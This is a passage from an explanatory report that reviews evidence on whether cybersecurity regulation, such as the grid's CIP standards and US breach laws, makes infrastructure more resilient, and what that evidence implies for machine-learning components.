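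Researchers can use legal thresholds and deadlines to find groups to compare. They could compare towns just above and just below the 3,300-person threshold in America's water law, or EU countries that are adopting NIS2 in different years. Comparing two styles of regulation is harder, because both groups need binding rules with similar fines and inspections. If one country combines detailed rules with large fines and another combines broad duties with small fines, the fines could explain any difference in resilience.

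Incident counts can also mislead, because new rules often add a duty to report, which can raise the recorded number of attacks while the true number falls. Researchers also can't assume that operators follow the rules they claim to follow. *Beyond the IT Checklist* (Jablonski, Wells and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of US defence contractors in which 69 per cent claimed to meet a federal security standard but only 30 per cent passed a verified assessment.

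One way to measure lost service is to add up the shortfall over time:

*L* = ∫ (1 − *Q*(*t*)) d*t*

Here *Q*(*t*) is the share of normal service that customers receive at time *t*. If half a town's homes have no water for six hours, *L* equals the loss of the whole town's supply for three hours. *L* would probably be close to zero for the July 2026 attack on Braham's treatment plant, because the water tower kept supplying the town, but a count of successful intrusions would include the attack.

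Finally, serious disruptions are rare. If 2 per cent of utilities suffered one each year and a new rule halved that rate, a one-year study would need about 2,300 utilities in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With ten years of data, it would need only about 230 in each group, but attackers' methods and the rules would probably change in that time.

### Evidence from stolen data

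Thefts of personal data are common, and many US laws require companies to disclose them, so researchers can count them. *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation* (Thaw, 2014) uses breaches from 2000 to 2010 to compare two styles of regulation. Federal rules for health and finance were management-based, and industry helped regulators set the standards. State laws required companies to disclose breaches but exempted companies that had taken a specified precaution, usually encryption. Thaw treats these state laws as prescriptive in practice because the exemption gave companies a strong reason to take that precaution.

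Organisations under both kinds of law prevented breaches substantially better than those under only one. Thaw's interviews with chief information security officers suggest a possible reason. The state laws made companies rely less on their technical staff, and the federal rules made them rely on those staff more. A company that only encrypted its records might neglect other weaknesses, and one that only wrote a plan might leave out encryption.

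This was not an experiment, and banks and hospitals differ from other companies in ways that could affect their breach rates. The early figures are probably incomplete too, since the first state disclosure law took effect only in 2003.

Grindal (2021), in *What Work?*, examined four US interventions separately: a Massachusetts data security law, a federal health-records law, a federal case against the Wyndham hotel chain and New York's cybersecurity rules for financial companies. He used a segmented regression, which estimates whether the number of breaches changed when a rule took effect. In its usual form, the number of breaches *Y* in period *t* is:

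*Yₜ* = *a* + *bt* + *cDₜ* + *d*(*t* − *T*)*Dₜ* + error

*T* is the date of the rule, and *Dₜ* is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. *b* is the existing trend, *c* is any sudden change, and *d* is any change in the trend's slope. Grindal also controlled for reporting requirements and for rules that took effect in phases.

Three of the four interventions had no detectable effect. New York's rules were followed by about 27 fewer breaches in the next year. Grindal suggests that differences in scope, content and penalties may explain why only New York's rules appeared to work, and he does not expect the same effect everywhere. The New York result could also be due to chance. If each of four tests has a 5 per cent risk of a false positive, the risk of at least one is about 19 per cent.

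All four interventions encouraged companies to run their own security programmes and threatened civil penalties. The results therefore give reason not to assume that management-based rules work, but they can't show whether prescriptive rules would have worked better.

Neither study's findings apply easily to infrastructure. Encrypting customer records makes them less useful to a thief but doesn't help a water company restart its pumps. The company could prevent every theft of customer data and still lose control of its valves, or suffer a huge theft without any interruption to the water supply. Still, Thaw's result makes it more plausible that a short list of required measures and a duty to plan can cover each other's gaps, and this could be true of waterworks as well as banks.

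### Did mandatory rules make the grid safer?

The North American grid should be a good place to study this, because its Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards have been mandatory for more than 15 years. But most researchers have asked experts for their opinions instead of measuring attacks or power cuts.

For *The Effect of North American Electric Reliability Corporation Critical Infrastructure Protection Standards*, Ladendorff (2014) interviewed 13 people with experience implementing the standards. Seven thought the standards had made the grid more reliable, four thought they had not, one was neutral and one did not know. Even if she had chosen the 13 at random, the share of all such experts who saw an improvement could plausibly have been from about 25 to 81 per cent.

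Supporters said that before the standards, it was not unusual for a company's office network to connect to its control systems. The standards led companies to separate the two and install firewalls, and made some small utilities aware of threats they had known little about. Sceptics cited the paperwork, money diverted from other uses, and physical attacks, which one considered a more immediate danger.

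Some potential participants withdrew, one on legal advice. Others told Ladendorff they "had better not" take part. If they feared annoying the regulator, her sample may contain too few of its critics, although people with a bad security record would also have had reason to stay away.

An Idaho National Laboratory article, *The effect of the NERC CIP standards*, examines whether any data support the belief that the standards made the grid more secure. It appears to draw on the same research as Ladendorff's dissertation, since the titles are nearly the same and, according to Control Global, she later worked at the laboratory. The two should not count as separate confirmations.

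Aaron Clark-Ginsberg and Rebecca Slayton concluded that the standards reduced many but not all cyber risks and may sometimes have made them worse, according to CIRI's *Regulating Complex Critical Infrastructure Risks* (2019), a summary from a research institute at the University of Illinois.

Attempts to avoid the rules are one way that could happen. The most common theme in Ladendorff's interviews, raised by seven of the 13 interviewees, was that companies had removed equipment so that the standards would not apply to it. Removing a networked device can improve security by giving an intruder one less way in. But a company that puts off an upgrade for the same reason may keep an older, weaker device or go without readings that would have revealed an attack.

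For *An Improvised Patchwork*, Atkins and Lawson (2021) interviewed more than 40 policymakers and senior managers about US cybersecurity policy in several infrastructure sectors. Policy seemed to succeed mainly where cyberattacks threatened a company's operations and where regulators put pressure on it. This supports regulation, but the two influences are hard to separate, because a pipeline company that loses income whenever it shuts down has a reason to protect itself with or without a regulator.

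Atkins and Lawson also found that government agencies worked better with industry when they had a long relationship with the sector, technical expertise and resources to help companies. The same style of rule might therefore succeed under one agency and fail under another. They judged how well the policy worked in each sector, which is broader than the amount of service that companies maintained during attacks.

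### What compliance can leave open

Researchers can look for weaknesses in a rule before an attack happens by reading it closely for problems that would remain even if an operator followed it perfectly. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) did this for three US standards: the rules for federal tax data, the rules for card payments, and one part of the grid's CIP rules. At least three researchers checked each standard line by line and kept only the problems they all agreed on. Four experts then assessed some of the results, using "confirmed" for a problem if they had seen it or its consequences in practice and "plausible" if it could occur elsewhere.

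| Standard | Controls | Problems found | Assessed | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax data | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Card payments | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Grid (CIP-007-6) | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

Of the 36 confirmed problems, 35 come from the tax and card standards, so the total is weaker evidence against compliance as a measure of security than it seems. Stevens and colleagues also prioritized the most serious problems when choosing which to show the experts, so the results can't be generalized to all 148.

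The only grid expert had helped write the CIP standards, which might have made him lenient. But he also had a good reason to consider many of the problems unlikely, since the researchers had read one standard on its own and other CIP standards help to protect the same equipment.

He confirmed one problem, that companies have to keep only 90 days of event logs, although skilled intruders can remain in a network for years. He judged the most serious grid problem plausible: the researchers had found no requirement for companies to keep a realistic copy of their systems for testing patches. A software change had shut down a nuclear power plant in March 2008, so a company that installed patches promptly but without testing could cause the kind of failure it was trying to prevent.

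Some rules discouraged good security. The tax standard required regular password changes, which can lead people to write their passwords down. Under the card standard, assessors checked certain safeguards only if a company had them, so a company could avoid failing those checks by not having those safeguards. The grid expert also objected that companies could be fined for weaknesses they had reported themselves, and that attackers could use public information to find smaller power stations with fewer required protections.

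All four experts had seen auditors use these standards as line-by-line checklists, which makes the literal reading more realistic. But operators can do more than a standard requires. New York City, which supplied the two tax-data experts, had extra safeguards against several of the problems. The audit therefore describes the weakest system that could pass, and it doesn't show how many operators run one.

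Jablonski and colleagues collected a wider range of US policy documents, 292 from 2000 to 2025, and sorted their main requirements by purpose. The table covers the 125 requirements for systems that control physical equipment.

| Purpose | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Preparing for an attack | 68 |
| Keeping essential functions going during one | 46 |
| Restoring service | 8 |
| Redesigning the system afterwards | 3 |

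Of the 46 requirements about keeping functions running, 28 referred operators to general IT standards, which cover areas such as passwords and audit trails but don't require an analysis of physical hazards. Seven of the eight requirements about restoring service were about coordination, such as notifying the government. An operator could meet them without showing that its equipment can return to a safe state when the computers fail.

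Recovery rules appear scarce partly because of how the researchers counted them. They assigned each requirement only one purpose and counted some rules about safe shutdown under "keeping essential functions going". Their collection also leans heavily towards military documents, and a simple count gives an obscure instruction as much weight as a rule that binds every large power company. They acknowledge that they studied policy texts, not what operators do.

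An earlier US directive for passenger railways required network separation, but a rule proposed in 2024 would let operators choose their own measures under a "performance-based" programme. Jablonski and colleagues call this a possible regression. Their concern is justified if railways use the new freedom to drop the separation, but we can't tell from the proposal's wording whether they would.

### A higher baseline or more paperwork?

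For *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations*, Sahin, Sahin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people who had applied, audited, drafted or advised on the CIP standards. Their answers show that the argument over compliance is about more than whether to support or oppose regulation.

| View | Number out of 22 |
|---|---|
| The standards provide baseline security | 22 |
| Preparing for an audit takes a great deal of time | 22 |
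| Fines are essential to ensure compliance | 17 |
| Some utilities take staff away from operations and maintenance to prepare | 16 |
| Fines are not a strong enough deterrent | 12 |
| Audit preparation takes more effort than its security value justifies | 10 |

The case for mandates is that companies left basic security gaps without them. Ladendorff's participants described missing firewalls and office networks connected to control systems, even though good advice was available. Dempsey argues that decades of relying on voluntary cooperation left important American systems vulnerable. The July 2026 attacks on water utilities, which have few binding cyber rules, seem to support him. But water utilities also tend to have less money and fewer specialists than the companies that run the high-voltage grid, so the attacks can't show how much difference binding rules would have made.

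Critics can point to the time companies spend proving compliance. One participant recalled a company spending about 2,000 hours gathering evidence for an audit, roughly a year's work for one person. That would take up 2 per cent of a 50-person security team's year, but half of a two-person team's. Stevens and colleagues' grid expert said companies often spend a year preparing for an audit, which normally happens every three years.

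Strict enforcement adds to the burden. Fourteen of Sahin's participants described a zero-tolerance policy, under which a single missed patch is a violation. A company that makes 10,000 patching decisions a year and gets 99.9 per cent of them right would have ten violations to report. Staff who fear a penalty will attend to each one, even if a more serious weakness that no rule covers remains unfixed. Eight participants also thought that distrust of the authorities made utilities hesitate to report incidents, which would leave regulators knowing less about the attacks.

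Both sides can be right if the benefits come early and the costs continue. A company installs its first firewall once, but it has to produce evidence for every audit. *How can we effectively regulate grid security?* argues that the CIP standards have made the grid much more secure, but that growing problems could lead people to see them as doing more harm than good. Repeated audits still have some value, because firewall settings change and staff forget to remove old accounts.

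These interviews don't establish how large either effect is, and nobody compared the hours spent on audits with the number of attacks prevented. Sahin and colleagues recruited people largely through professional networks, and most had worked on applying the standards, so they had dealt with the paperwork themselves. The questions also focused on problems. On the other hand, people whose careers depend on the standards may overrate their benefits.

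Some of the burden comes from the audits rather than the rules. Sixteen participants had met auditors from office IT backgrounds who did not understand OT, so utility staff had to spend audit time explaining the basics. Twelve thought simpler evidence-gathering would help. Fourteen discussed longer gaps between audits for companies with good records, which would reward security work without changing the required measures.

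### Small and large utilities need different rules

Sahin's participants had also experienced two styles within the same set of standards, and neither satisfied everyone. Nineteen described most CIP standards as very prescriptive, and 17 said the newer ones tended to set outcomes.

Eight participants thought requirements needed detailed wording so that utilities and auditors would understand them the same way. But 16 warned that detailed rules become insecure if nobody updates them. The password standard, for example, requires at least eight characters of three or more types. One participant complained that it rules out long, simple passphrases, which many security specialists now prefer.

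Fourteen said outcome-based standards could be difficult for utilities. One such standard requires a plan for managing risks from suppliers but leaves most of the details to the company, and some utilities struggled to write the plan. Six said such standards made audits longer and more exhausting, because the utility and the auditor could interpret the same words differently. Seven thought that flexibility suited large utilities but that small ones needed step-by-step instructions.

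Sahin and colleagues therefore propose rules that require certain outcomes and offer an optional list of detailed steps. A small utility could follow the steps, while a large one could use another method if it achieved the same result. Thaw studied a different mix, in which companies faced both kinds of legal pressure, so his finding only loosely supports the proposal. The optional list could also become a minimum that nobody exceeds, since following it would be the easiest way to satisfy an auditor.

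Slow updating is as much a weakness of the CIP process as of prescriptive rules. One participant said a standard could take two to four years to come into force, partly because so many organisations have to agree on it. The standard on monitoring internal networks took only about a year after the federal regulator ordered it, but another participant worried that its drafters had not understood how it would affect utilities.

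### What carries over to learned components

None of these studies measures whether regulation changed the outcome of an attack on a learned component. Some of their findings still apply, particularly those about how organisations behave.

Rules that keep intruders off OT networks should also make it harder to falsify a pressure reading or poison an anomaly detector's training data, because both usually require network access. This inference is based on how the attacks work, not on Grindal's breach figures. It doesn't hold for attacks that need no such access, such as putting stickers on a road sign or placing a heater beside a public weather station.

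If auditors with a background in office IT struggle to judge a pump controller, they will probably struggle even more to judge whether a model can withstand manipulated inputs. A utility could then spend months documenting its model without anyone testing it. Small utilities would probably want specific instructions here too, but a regulator can't give reliable ones until researchers know which defences work.

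Companies may also try to keep models outside the rules, as some did with other equipment. A power company could have a model recommend actions instead of carrying them out, so that the model falls into a less strict legal category. That would improve security only if staff checked the recommendations. A company might also decide against a useful anomaly detector because auditors would have another device to inspect.

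The numerical results don't apply to machine-learning systems. A fall of 27 data breaches among New York's financial companies doesn't show how many false forecasts a similar rule would prevent. The 36 confirmed problems in Stevens and colleagues' audit concern conventional controls such as backups and user accounts, so they don't show what share of weaknesses in machine-learning models a standard would miss.

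Regulators could get more direct evidence without waiting for real attacks by staging the false-weather test described earlier at utilities just above and just below a legal threshold, then comparing how many noticed. If 35 per cent of regulated utilities and 15 per cent of the others noticed, testing about 70 utilities in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Regulators should choose the utilities at random, because volunteers might be better prepared than other utilities.
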